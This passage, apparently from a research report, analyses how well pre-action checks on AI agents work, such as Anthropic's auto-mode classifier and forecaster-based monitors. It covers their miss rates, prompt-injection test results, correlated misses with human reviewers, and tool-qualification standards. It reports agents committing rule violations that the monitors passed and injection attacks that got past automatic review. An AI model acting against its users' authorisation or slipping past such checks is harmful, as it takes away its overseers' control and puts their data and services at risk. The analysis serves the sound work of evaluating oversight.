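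With those edits left out, the classifier still missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%). The unchecked edits therefore explain only a small part of the difference from 17%, most of which probably comes from the harder cases. Errors by the model that judged the actions also seem to explain little of the difference. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

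The stress test also shows that a pass can be worthless as evidence. Of the 204 actions that auto mode let through, 115 were unsafe, or 56.4%. Of all 253 actions, 56.1% were unsafe. Knowing that an action had passed therefore told you practically nothing about whether it was safe. In general:

Odds of harm after a pass = odds of harm before × *m* / (1 − *f*)

At Anthropic's rates, unsafe actions pass about 0.17 times as often as safe ones, so a pass cuts the odds of harm to roughly a sixth of what they were. In the stress test, auto mode passed 81% of the unsafe actions and 80% of the safe ones, a ratio of about 1.01, so a pass barely changed the odds.

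Ji and colleagues say their result should not be read as the rate on production traffic and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. They tested one model on four artificial tasks in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But a company also can't assume that its own work resembles Anthropic's test. "Free some disk space" is the kind of loosely worded request that Ji and colleagues tested, and a similar-looking volume that belongs to someone else is a near match for the intended target.

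### Accurate forecasts that miss the risks

Auto mode mainly judges whether an action is authorised. Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on misses by checks that, like the storage simulator, predict an action's consequences. In their test of seven models, described earlier, each forecast covered a single step, either the proposed action or a later one, up to five steps ahead in office tasks and two in simulated household tasks.

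Zhao and colleagues reported recall, the share of risky steps that a model flagged, which equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. For several models, recall fell at later steps while accuracy held up. One model's recall stayed fairly stable, and some models' recall recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

Choosing a check by its accuracy could mean choosing the one that misses more of the cases it is meant to catch. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, forecast the sixth step in two ways. Simulating each step in turn gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging the sixth step directly.

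These results are only indirect evidence about delayed harm. Each later step had its own label, so a model had to predict both what the agent would do next and whether that would be risky. Some of the fall in recall may come from wrong predictions of the agent's actions. The test also did not cover the kind of delay in the storage example, where the original deletion would cause harm later without any further action by the agent.

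Zhao and colleagues then tested whether agents became safer when a check blocked actions forecast to be risky. The table gives scores out of 100 for safety and task completion in the office tasks. The last row shows the results with the forecasts reversed, so the check blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky.

| Check | Qwen3.5-27B: safety, completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety, completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety, completion |
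|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8, 83.6 | 64.4, 85.7 | 69.5, 88.1 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1, 82.4 | 74.5, 77.3 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7, 78.3 | 73.8, 78.6 | 82.4, 89.7 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1, 13.7 | 87.4, 19.8 | 100.0, 4.7 |

Every agent got its highest safety score with the reversed forecasts. This is probably because most actions are harmless, so the check blocked nearly everything and the agents did too little to break many rules. A good safety score therefore doesn't prove that a check has a low false-negative rate.

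Qwen's safety score also rose after a less drastic change to the forecast, in which the researchers replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. Because the forecast kept its original judgment about whether the action was risky, this test shows that the agent didn't need the explanation, but not that a check with random verdicts would work as well. GLM's score rose too, but Gemini's fell.

Sandbox results beat forecasts by about ten points for Gemini but were no better than forecasts for the other two agents. All three agents still committed violations despite the sandbox results.

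The earlier example of an agent going ahead after a zero-risk forecast is one of three cases. In each, an agent prepared an action, chose to consult the forecaster and took its score of zero as reassurance to go ahead without changes. In one, earlier checks already supported publishing the material, and the benchmark found no violation. In another, the forecaster found no overreach in a compliance filing, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. The third run, about a dispute over a video, also had a violation. Three selected cases can't show how common this is.

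In a household task, a forecaster's output described pouring water beside a live power strip as hazardous but gave it a risk score of 0.45. The threshold for blocking was 0.7, so the action passed, and the run failed its safety check. A log that kept only the verdict would not show that the forecaster had identified the hazard.

### When a test finds no misses

A company might place known harmful actions among real ones, a method called seeded testing, and find that its check catches them all. If the true false-negative rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. The usual upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

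Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits them with stressing that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to bound a rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%.

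For the false-negative rate, *n* is the number of harmful actions, not the number of all actions. Suppose the company investigates all 10,000 actions in the worked example and finds that the check caught all 20 harmful ones. With *n* = 20, the upper bound on the false-negative rate is about 14%. Using *n* = 10,000 gives a bound of 3 in 10,000, but that bound applies to the share of all actions that are both harmful and passed by the check. That share is small mainly because the agent seldom proposes anything harmful.

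A clean result can still be strong evidence against common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong for tests that try to make a model produce harmful outputs. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs, that result is about 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test can barely distinguish those two rates. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for rare harms, because no practical number of test prompts would be enough.

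The cases must also be independent. Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, the company that ran the test, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would.

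Kaur describes a standard correction. If each scenario has *k* attempts and *ρ* is the correlation between them, then:

Effective number of cases ≈ *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*]

If the repeats were fully independent (*ρ* = 0), the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If they always gave the same result (*ρ* = 1), there would effectively be only 72 cases, and the bound would be about 4%. With *ρ* = 0.5 it would be about 2.3%. Kaur notes that using the effective number of cases this way is only an approximation, but the bound does rise as the repeats become more correlated. Variations on one scenario raise the same issue. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guardrails respect a user's authorisation, states that its 160 test inputs cover only 40 independent scenarios.

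Those 720 attempts are also very weak evidence of how often auto mode misses attacks, because the attacks hardly ever worked without it. With the permission checks off, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. *R-BED* recommends comparing results with a control on and off, and that comparison is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automatic review, so roughly three in ten of the attacks that would have worked still succeeded.

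Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, said he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack through a malicious software package, which shows why the choice of scenarios matters as much as their number.

Even a large test with no misses bounds the miss rate only for cases like those in the test. Kaur points out that such a test places no limit on harm in real use without some assumption linking the two. The storage company could seed 300 harmful deletions, see the simulator catch every one, and correctly calculate an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. But if every seeded deletion would harm a service listed in the inventory, the simulator could still miss every deletion that harms an unlisted one, such as the billing job.

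## Are a check and a human reviewer two safeguards or one?

Suppose the storage simulator misses 17% of harmful deletions, and an engineer working without it misses 50%. Together they would miss 8.5% (17% × 50%) only if the engineer is as good at catching the harmful deletions that the simulator misses as at catching the others.

Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the check misses and *r* the share that the reviewer misses. Then:

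Share that both miss = *m* × *r* + covariance

The covariance is the average of (check's result − *m*) × (reviewer's result − *r*) over all harmful actions, where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the check and the reviewer tend to miss the same actions, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The check and the human reviewer will probably miss the same harmful actions more often than if their errors were independent, mainly because some actions are hard for both to recognise as harmful and because the reviewer may defer to the check when it has passed an action.

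### Some actions are hard for both

Here is an invented example in which the reviewer never sees the check's verdict. Half the harmful deletions are obvious and half are obscure:

| Harmful deletions | Check misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Obscure | 29% | 80% | 23.2% |
| All | 17% | 50% | 12.1% |

Within each row, the check and the reviewer miss harmful deletions independently, so multiplying their miss rates gives the rate at which both miss. Multiplying their overall miss rates for harmful deletions gives 8.5%, which is 3.6 percentage points too low, because obscure deletions are hard for both the check and the reviewer to catch.

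Something similar seems to have happened in Anthropic's study, where paid testers each saw one dangerous command in a permission prompt. Anthropic published the number of commands that the testers refused (143), that auto mode blocked (937), that only auto mode blocked (800) and that only the testers refused (6). The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
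|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If a tester's refusal could also have stopped a command, 110 would still have got through. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught six.

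This probably happened because some commands looked harmless, or at least authorised, to both the testers and the classifier. The testers can't have been deferring to the classifier, because they apparently saw no verdict from it.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since six catches out of 116 gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. But that calculation is based on the 116 cases being independent. If many testers saw the same few commands, one or two hard ones could account for much of the gap.

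Dependence was also a smaller problem here than the testers' tendency to approve nearly everything. It reduced their catches by about ten, but even if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have let through about 100 of the 116.

### Why separate development doesn't make failures independent

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same critical program to make it more reliable. Even if the teams never communicate, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 may fail together more often than one input in a million, the rate expected if their failures were independent.

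Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually wrong. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If two programs come from this population independently, the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives:

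Chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is positive unless every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. So even two programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than you'd expect from multiplying their failure rates. If one fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five inputs. The easiest input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. An average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.0034% chance that two programs fail together. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Agents' actions may well follow the same pattern, with many routine commands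 and a few unusual ones that cause most of the trouble.

A simulator and an engineer differ more than two programs written to one specification, so Eckhardt and Lee's model is probably too pessimistic for them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, *θ*A and *θ*B, and the covariance between them replaces the variance:

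Chance that both fail = (average of *θ*A) × (average of *θ*B) + covariance of *θ*A and *θ*B

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair does better than it would if the two failed independently. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

It is hard to know in advance that a pair will work this way. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one experiment and a negative one in another, but that the negative case was rather contrived. The models also describe averages over many possible versions, so a company can learn from them that a different kind of reviewer is a good idea, but not how often its own engineer and simulator will both miss something.

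### The reviewer defers to the pass

In these models, neither the check nor the reviewer has access to the other's answer. But an engineer who reads "no harm predicted" before deciding has seen the check's answer, and automation bias may make them less likely to notice a harm that it missed.

In that case, the engineer's miss rate without the simulator is the wrong number to use. What matters is how often they miss a harmful action that the check has just passed:

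Share that both miss = *m* × (reviewer's miss rate on harmful actions that the check passed)

To continue with invented numbers, suppose the engineer catches half of harmful deletions when working alone but only a tenth of those that come with a pass from the simulator. The share that gets through is then 17% × 90% = 15.3%. A company that multiplied the separate rates would get 8.5% and think the engineer had caught half of the simulator's misses instead of a tenth.

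A drop in the engineer's catch rate from half to a tenth is steeper than the drop in Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study, where the catch rate for unmarked cancers roughly halved. If the engineer's rate also halved, to a quarter, 12.8% would get through.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, models this situation. It first considers a procedure in which the reader examines the mammogram without the computer's help and then looks at the computer's marks. If readers worked this way, the reader and the computer would provide two parallel chances to notice a suspicious area. But only the reader would judge whether that area was a cancer, so the computer would offer no protection against a wrong judgement.

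But they doubted that readers could be relied on to keep the steps separate, even unconsciously. They therefore proposed a more general model that lets the computer's output affect everything the reader does:

Reader's miss rate = *r*₁ × (1 − *m*) + *r*₂ × *m*

Here *m* is the computer's miss rate, *r*₁ is the reader's miss rate on cancers that the computer marked correctly, and *r*₂ is the reader's miss rate on those it failed to mark. All three can differ between types of case. Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with made-up but realistic numbers:

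| Cancers | Share of cancers | *m* | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If the developers cut the computer's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their current level, the reader's miss rate falls only to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though these are only a tenth of the total. Readers depend heavily on a correct mark for difficult cancers but do nearly as well without one on easy cancers.

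The storage company could make the same mistake by lowering the simulator's average miss rate. That would do little good if most of the additional deletions it caught were ones an engineer would have stopped anyway.

A large gap between *r*₁ and *r*₂ doesn't prove that the computer sways the reader. Strigini and colleagues point out that a group of cases may mix easy ones, which both usually get right, with hard ones, which both usually get wrong. The gap would then appear even if the reader ignored the computer. Similarly, if an agent's log shows that a company's engineers approved most of the actions the check wrongly passed, the company can't tell from the log whether the check's approval misled them or the actions were just hard to judge.

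The radiologist makes the final decision on every mammogram, but a pre-action check can block an action by itself. If its blocks are final, harmful actions get through only when the check misses them. If engineers can override the blocks, some harmful actions that the check caught will get through as well. In the example above, if engineers override 5% of the correct blocks, another 4.2% of harmful deletions get through, for a total of about 19.5%. The company would then have been better off with the simulator alone, which misses 17%.

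### Independent layers in process safety

Chemical plants and fuel depots often have several protections against the same accident, such as an alarm and an automatic shut-off valve. Engineers there use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the failure probabilities of these layers to estimate how often all of them will fail. The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent.

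*Independent protection layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, requires such a layer to be able to stop an accident without being affected by the event that started it or by any other layer. Independence is one of seven attributes the layer needs. Others include reliability, regular auditing and control over changes, so a fully independent reviewer could still not qualify.

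Counting two checks as separate safeguards can greatly lower a risk estimate, as a case from British fuel storage shows. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. Regulators later asked similar sites for layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes one in which an operator read a tank's gauge and a second operator confirmed the level by dipping the tank. The study gave each operator an error rate of one in 1,000, then multiplied the rates to get one in a million.

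Chambers and Pearson objected that the study had no good evidence for the figure of one in 1,000, which specialists considered very low for a human operator. Their more important objection was that two people who work together at the same site are likely to influence each other. Official guidance warned that a second operator's check may add little, and sometimes nothing. If the second operator repeated the first one's errors half the time, the combined rate would be one in 2,000, or 500 times the rate in the study.

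The second operator at least measured the level in a different way, but an engineer who approves a deletion after reading the simulator's output may not have checked anything independently.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, would not accept a claim that an operator is an independent layer of protection if the operator relies on the sensor and alarm display of the ordinary control system they are supposed to back up. It would also reject the claim if the operator has other demands on their time. The engineer in the storage example would probably fail on both grounds, since the inventory corresponds to the sensor and the pass record to the display.

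The inventory could also have caused the dangerous proposal. The agent may have chosen that volume because the inventory listed no service that used it. If so, one missing entry led the agent to propose the deletion and the simulator to pass it, and it would have misled the engineer too if they had looked there. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes a rule for plants that addresses a similar problem. A safety system may not share a device with another system if that device's failure could both create a dangerous situation and disable the safety system, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

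Consulting a second document may not solve this. Chambers and Pearson warn that published sources of reliability data often repeat each other's figures, so their agreement can be misleading. Likewise, if someone compiled the company's list of active jobs from the inventory, that list would also omit the billing job.

### When a dependent reviewer still helps

Jin and Summers (2016) argue in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* that refusing to count a partly dependent layer at all can be too pessimistic. They recommend modelling the shared parts explicitly, using a long-distance gas pipeline as an example. In the storage example, an engineer who catches one in ten of the simulator's misses is still useful, especially if one of the misses caught would have destroyed the company's only copy of its data.

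Software experiments support this. Littlewood and colleagues describe a well-known one by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions clearly did not fail independently. Even so, groups of three versions using majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were less reliable than some single versions, though, so a company can't assume its own combination will do well.

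If blocks are final and the reviewer can only refuse what the check has passed, adding the reviewer can't directly increase the number of misses. (It could do so indirectly, if developers made the check more permissive because a person was there.) But adding a check to a careful reviewer can make things worse. Suppose an engineer working alone misses only 10% of harmful deletions, but misses 90% of those that the simulator has passed. With the simulator in place, 15.3% get through. In general, the check helps only if:

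*m* × (reviewer's miss rate after a pass) < (reviewer's miss rate without the check)

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so almost any check would have been an improvement for people like them. A check would have to be much better to be an improvement for a specialist who already investigates every deletion.

The best argument for counting the reviewer as a second safeguard is that they may have information the check lacks. An engineer who set up the billing job, or who thinks to phone the finance team, could easily catch a deletion that the simulator would pass every time. Suppose the reviewer's miss rates in the table of invented numbers above were reversed, so that they missed 80% of the deletions that were easy for the check and only 20% of the hard ones. They would still miss half overall, but only 4.9% would get past both, which is fewer than if the reviewer's misses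 were independent of the check's.

This is quite plausible for the auto mode misses in which the classifier mistook something the user had said for consent, because only the user knows what they meant by "clean up the PR". The paid testers lacked this knowledge because they were not working on their own projects, so six catches out of 116 may understate how many a real owner would catch.

But an owner who clicks "approve" without reading the command gets no benefit from knowing what they meant, and a pass may make them less likely to read it. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that failures are negatively correlated in a real application, and concluded that engineers have to measure how dependent the failures are. For the storage company, that means taking the harmful deletions that the simulator passed and counting how many its engineers refused when they could see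 the pass.

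## When may a tool's result replace a review?

If the storage company's engineers hardly ever refuse a deletion that the simulator has passed, the company might as well let the simulator decide alone. That could be reasonable, but somebody would have to show that the simulator is good enough. Developers of aircraft and cars face the same problem whenever a program takes over work that people used to do or check. They solve it with tool qualification, which means showing that people can rely on a tool for a particular task when nobody will check its output.

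The aviation and car standards both excuse a tool from qualification if someone is in a good position to catch its errors. A company can therefore either carry out a proper review or provide evidence about the tool. An engineer who reads "no harm predicted" and clicks "approve" has not done a proper review or provided any evidence about the tool.

### Aviation: qualify the tool or verify its output

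DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for tools. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts both in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, explains the basic rule in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.

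Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how people use it, not on how dangerous its errors could be. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into machine instructions, could put errors into an aircraft's software, but it usually needs no qualification because developers test the compiled software anyway. A program that generates code from diagrams does need qualification if nobody compares the code with the diagrams.

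A tool that can't introduce errors but can fail to detect them must be qualified unless someone confirms the activity it replaced. For the storage volume, someone would have to look for services that use it, as the simulator was supposed to do, and not just reread the simulator's log.

If a tool does need qualification, the required level depends on what it can get wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. Level A software is the most critical and level D the least. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

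| What the tool can do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such further use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. At TQL-5, the applicant needs no evidence of how the tool was developed and can test it as a black box. Most tools are at this level, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. From TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tool's developers must also examine the tools they used to build and test it. They must qualify any of those tools whose output nobody verifies, as the group explains in *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017).

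The middle row of the table is the most relevant to pass records. Suppose the company first uses the simulator only to automate a search of the inventory. Later, it lets engineers who see a pass skip a separate activity, phoning other teams. For the most critical software, that change would raise the required level from TQL-5 to TQL-4, even though the simulator is the same.

The FAA has a more specific rule for developers who build software from models and want simulation to replace some reviews. They should list each review objective that simulation will satisfy and show in detail how it fully satisfies each one. Ordinary reviews and analyses must cover the rest. A review of the deletion might aim to find every service that uses the volume, confirm that the agent has permission to delete it, and confirm that a usable backup exists. The simulator contributes only to the first of these objectives,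 and only for services in the inventory.

Qualification also applies to a specific system. A vendor can supply evidence, but users must still show that it fits their own environment. A storage company could not rely on a simulator just because another company had qualified it.

These rules are for tools that help people develop or verify software before it flies. A pre-action check runs while the agent is working, so an aviation regulator might well treat it as one of the safety functions of the system in operation and apply DO-178C to it directly. The tool rules are still a useful comparison because they address whether a tool's result can replace work that nobody did.

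### Cars: how likely is someone to catch the error?

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers software tools in its part 8. The method has three steps, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* summarises:

1. Rate the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could not introduce or fail to detect an error that affects safety, and TI2 in all other cases.
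2. Rate the chance that existing measures would prevent or detect the tool's erroneous output. TD1 means a high degree of confidence, TD2 a medium degree, and TD3 anything lower.
3. Read off the tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always leads to TCL1. With TI2, the ratings TD1, TD2 and TD3 lead to TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively.

TCL1 requires no qualification, and the other two levels do. If we treat the loss of the billing job as a safety hazard, the storage example works out as follows:

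| | Engineer reads only the pass record | Engineer independently looks for other users of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Could a wrong pass lead to harm? | Yes (TI2) | Yes (TI2) |
| Would someone catch the wrong pass? | Probably not (TD3) | Very probably, if the search is good (TD1) |
| Confidence level | TCL3 | TCL1 |
| Must the company qualify the simulator? | Yes | No |

The simulator is the same in both columns. Validas, a company that specialises in tool qualification, calls TCL1 the highest confidence level in *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* That could easily mislead someone, because the confidence may come entirely from the people and processes around the tool. Siemens, which sells design software, also stresses that the level depends on how a company uses the tool. So if the storage company obtained TCL1 by pointing to its careful engineers, it could not then cite TCL1 as a reason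 to stop using them.

The right-hand column also depends on the engineer being unusually good at finding errors. The ratings are matters of judgement, but "a high degree of confidence" is hard to defend for an ordinary reviewer. In the study of coding agents described earlier, participants fixed only 39% of the defects that had passed the tests. An engineer who performed like that would justify TD2 at best, and the company would then have to qualify the simulator despite having a reviewer.

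The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool: showing confidence from past use, evaluating how its makers developed it, validating the tool itself, or developing it to a safety standard. Which ones are suitable depends on how serious the hazard is. Past use would be weak evidence here because people seldom notice a wrong pass, though a company with thousands of pass records would find it the most tempting option. Validation would be much better if the company tested the simulator on deletions it knew were harmful.

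### Judging a simulation for one stated use

A tool can work exactly as specified and still make bad predictions because the specification left out part of the world. Simulation standards therefore also require evidence that the predictions are good enough for a particular decision.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the Columbia investigation, starts with the decision that a simulation will inform. Its matrix combines the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, with the simulation's influence on that decision. Influence is "controlling" when the simulation is the decision-maker's only information.

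Suppose that deleting the volume would disable the billing system until someone repaired it, which NASA might rate as a moderate consequence. If the engineer relies only on the simulator, its influence is controlling, and the deletion falls in the red part of the matrix, where the simulation is a clear candidate for the full standard. If the engineer relies mainly on observing the real systems, with limited support from the simulator, the same deletion falls in the green part, where the simulation isn't critical enough to call for the standard. But if the deletion could be catastrophic, it is at least yellow however little the simulator contributes, and managers and a technical authority must decide how much of the standard to apply.

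NASA then recommends rating the simulation and its results on 11 factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five of these expose most of what is wrong with the storage simulator. The last column assumes that the company has tested it only on deletions that affect services in the inventory:

| Factor | What level 4 requires | The storage simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Predictions match measurements of the real system across its full range of operation | No tests on unlisted services |
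| Proposed use | Inside the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses | Outside the range, because an unlisted job uses the volume |
| Input data | All known, traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate | An inventory with a missing job |
| Uncertainty | A statistical analysis of the result that includes all known sources | A bare verdict |
| Robustness | Knowledge of how most inputs affect the result | Unknown, though one extra inventory entry would reverse the verdict |

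The validated range, which NASA calls the domain of validation, encloses all the conditions under which the model's predictions compared well with real data. Outside that range, a good record only weakly supports the next prediction, as with the foam that hit Columbia. NASA also advises against combining the ratings, because in an average, a high rating for the code could offset a low one for the inventory, even though excellent code would not help find the billing job.

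Robustness is probably the easiest of these factors to check. The company could add an imaginary service that uses the volume and rerun the simulator. The verdict would change from "no harm" to "harm", so the pass depends on the inventory being complete. An engineer who knew this would have good reason to check the inventory first.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration follows a similar approach in the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). It builds on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained its nine steps in a webinar of the same title:

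- In steps 1 to 3, the manufacturer states the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), and assesses the risk that a wrong result would lead to harm.
- In steps 4 to 6, it plans what evidence to collect, sets targets according to the risk, and explains why that evidence would be enough.
- In steps 7 to 9, it collects the evidence, judges whether the result is adequate, and reports on the model's credibility.

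The question must be specific. Pathmanathan gives "Is the device safe?" as an example that is too broad. A better question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. "Is the deletion harmless?" is also too broad. The company could instead ask, "Will any service in the inventory lose data it needs in the next 35 days?" This wording makes it much easier to notice that the answer doesn't cover services outside the inventory.

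The manufacturer also sets its targets before it sees the results. In one of Pathmanathan's examples, it chooses whether to validate the model against one physical sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. A company that planned this way could not run the simulator on three convenient deletions and decide afterwards that three was enough. But the framework sets no fixed level of credibility, and a manufacturer that misses its targets may still argue that the results are adequate.

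Regulators of automated vehicles also require evidence about the simulator itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the simulation tools a manufacturer uses to test an automated driving system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has written technical guidance on this assessment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the wider regulation in March 2026.

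In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules also require continuous monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Monitoring can reveal failures that the simulations did not predict. The storage company would need similar monitoring for at least a month after each deletion to connect the deletion with the failed billing run.

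### What changes when the simulator is a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the simulator misses a particular harmful deletion in one run out of five. It would still pass three tests in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), so testers would need to run each case many times and report a rate. This makes validation more work, but engineers already assess simulations with random elements.

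The model may also change after the tests. The FAA expects developers to analyse the impact of any change to a qualified tool or its operating environment, and to reverify it where necessary. A company that uses a language model through a provider may not know when the provider updates it. Even an improved model can start missing things it used to catch, as auto mode's classifier did after Anthropic's fixes.

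The company could reduce this problem by using a fixed version of the model, but the systems the model predicts will keep changing. For example, a new billing job next week could make last month's validation irrelevant.

The hardest problem is defining the tool's domain of use. For falling debris, engineers can describe much of the domain with a few measurements, such as size, speed and angle, and then check whether a new impact lies inside the range they tested. Nobody has an equally simple set of measurements for everything an agent might do to a company's systems. Two storage volumes may have the same size and almost the same name, while one contains temporary files and the other contains the only copy of the company's customer records. If a tool correctly predicts how an action will affect the first volume, that is very little evidence that it will be right about the second.

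NASA (2026) addressed AI models in the new edition of the handbook that accompanies its standard. It advises treating models that predict how a real system will respond much like other simulations, and it considers the credibility of AI results often assessable by methods used for statistical models. Developers should validate the model on data independent of its training data. They should also seek evidence that:

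- there was enough training data for the confidence that the application needs
- the data covered abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- the model had not learned coincidental patterns
- the data was not so clean that the model would fail on messy real inputs

A company that rents a commercial language model usually can't provide much of this evidence, because it can't inspect the training data. Developers often don't release that data even for models they call open. NASA acknowledges that this may make evaluation "difficult or impossible".

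The handbook also leaves generative AI tools mostly outside its scope, although the standard's approach should apply to a language-model simulator because it predicts how a real system will respond. The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and likewise excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. These exclusions don't mean that either agency has found language models unfit for the purpose, but a company couldn't claim to have qualified its simulator just by following either document.

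### Could such a check qualify now?

There is a strong case against qualifying a language-model simulator to replace review when its task is as broad as "predict whether this action will do harm". The company can't define the range of actions that its tests cover, and it may be unable to show that the model didn't see the test cases in training. The tests will also include only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. This last weakness affects any simulator, and a conventional program using the same inventory would also have missed the billing job.

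Aviation accepts black-box testing at TQL-5, the level for most tools that can miss errors but not introduce them. This makes it less persuasive to argue that nobody can qualify a language model because nobody understands its inner workings. The objection is stronger at TQL-4, where the applicant also needs evidence about how the tool was developed. For the most critical aircraft software, a tool needs TQL-4 if its pass also justifies skipping some other activity.

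Supporters of qualification can point to the purpose of DO-330. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, says in *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools if they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. Some manual reviews, like those by Anthropic's paid testers, are so undependable that a tool could easily match them.

If a check does better than a distracted reviewer, that is a good reason to use it, but a weaker reason to record its pass as a completed review. Under the FAA's rule for simulation, the test is whether the simulation fully satisfies the review's objective. If the objective is to find every service that uses the volume, it isn't enough for the simulator to outperform an engineer who never looked.

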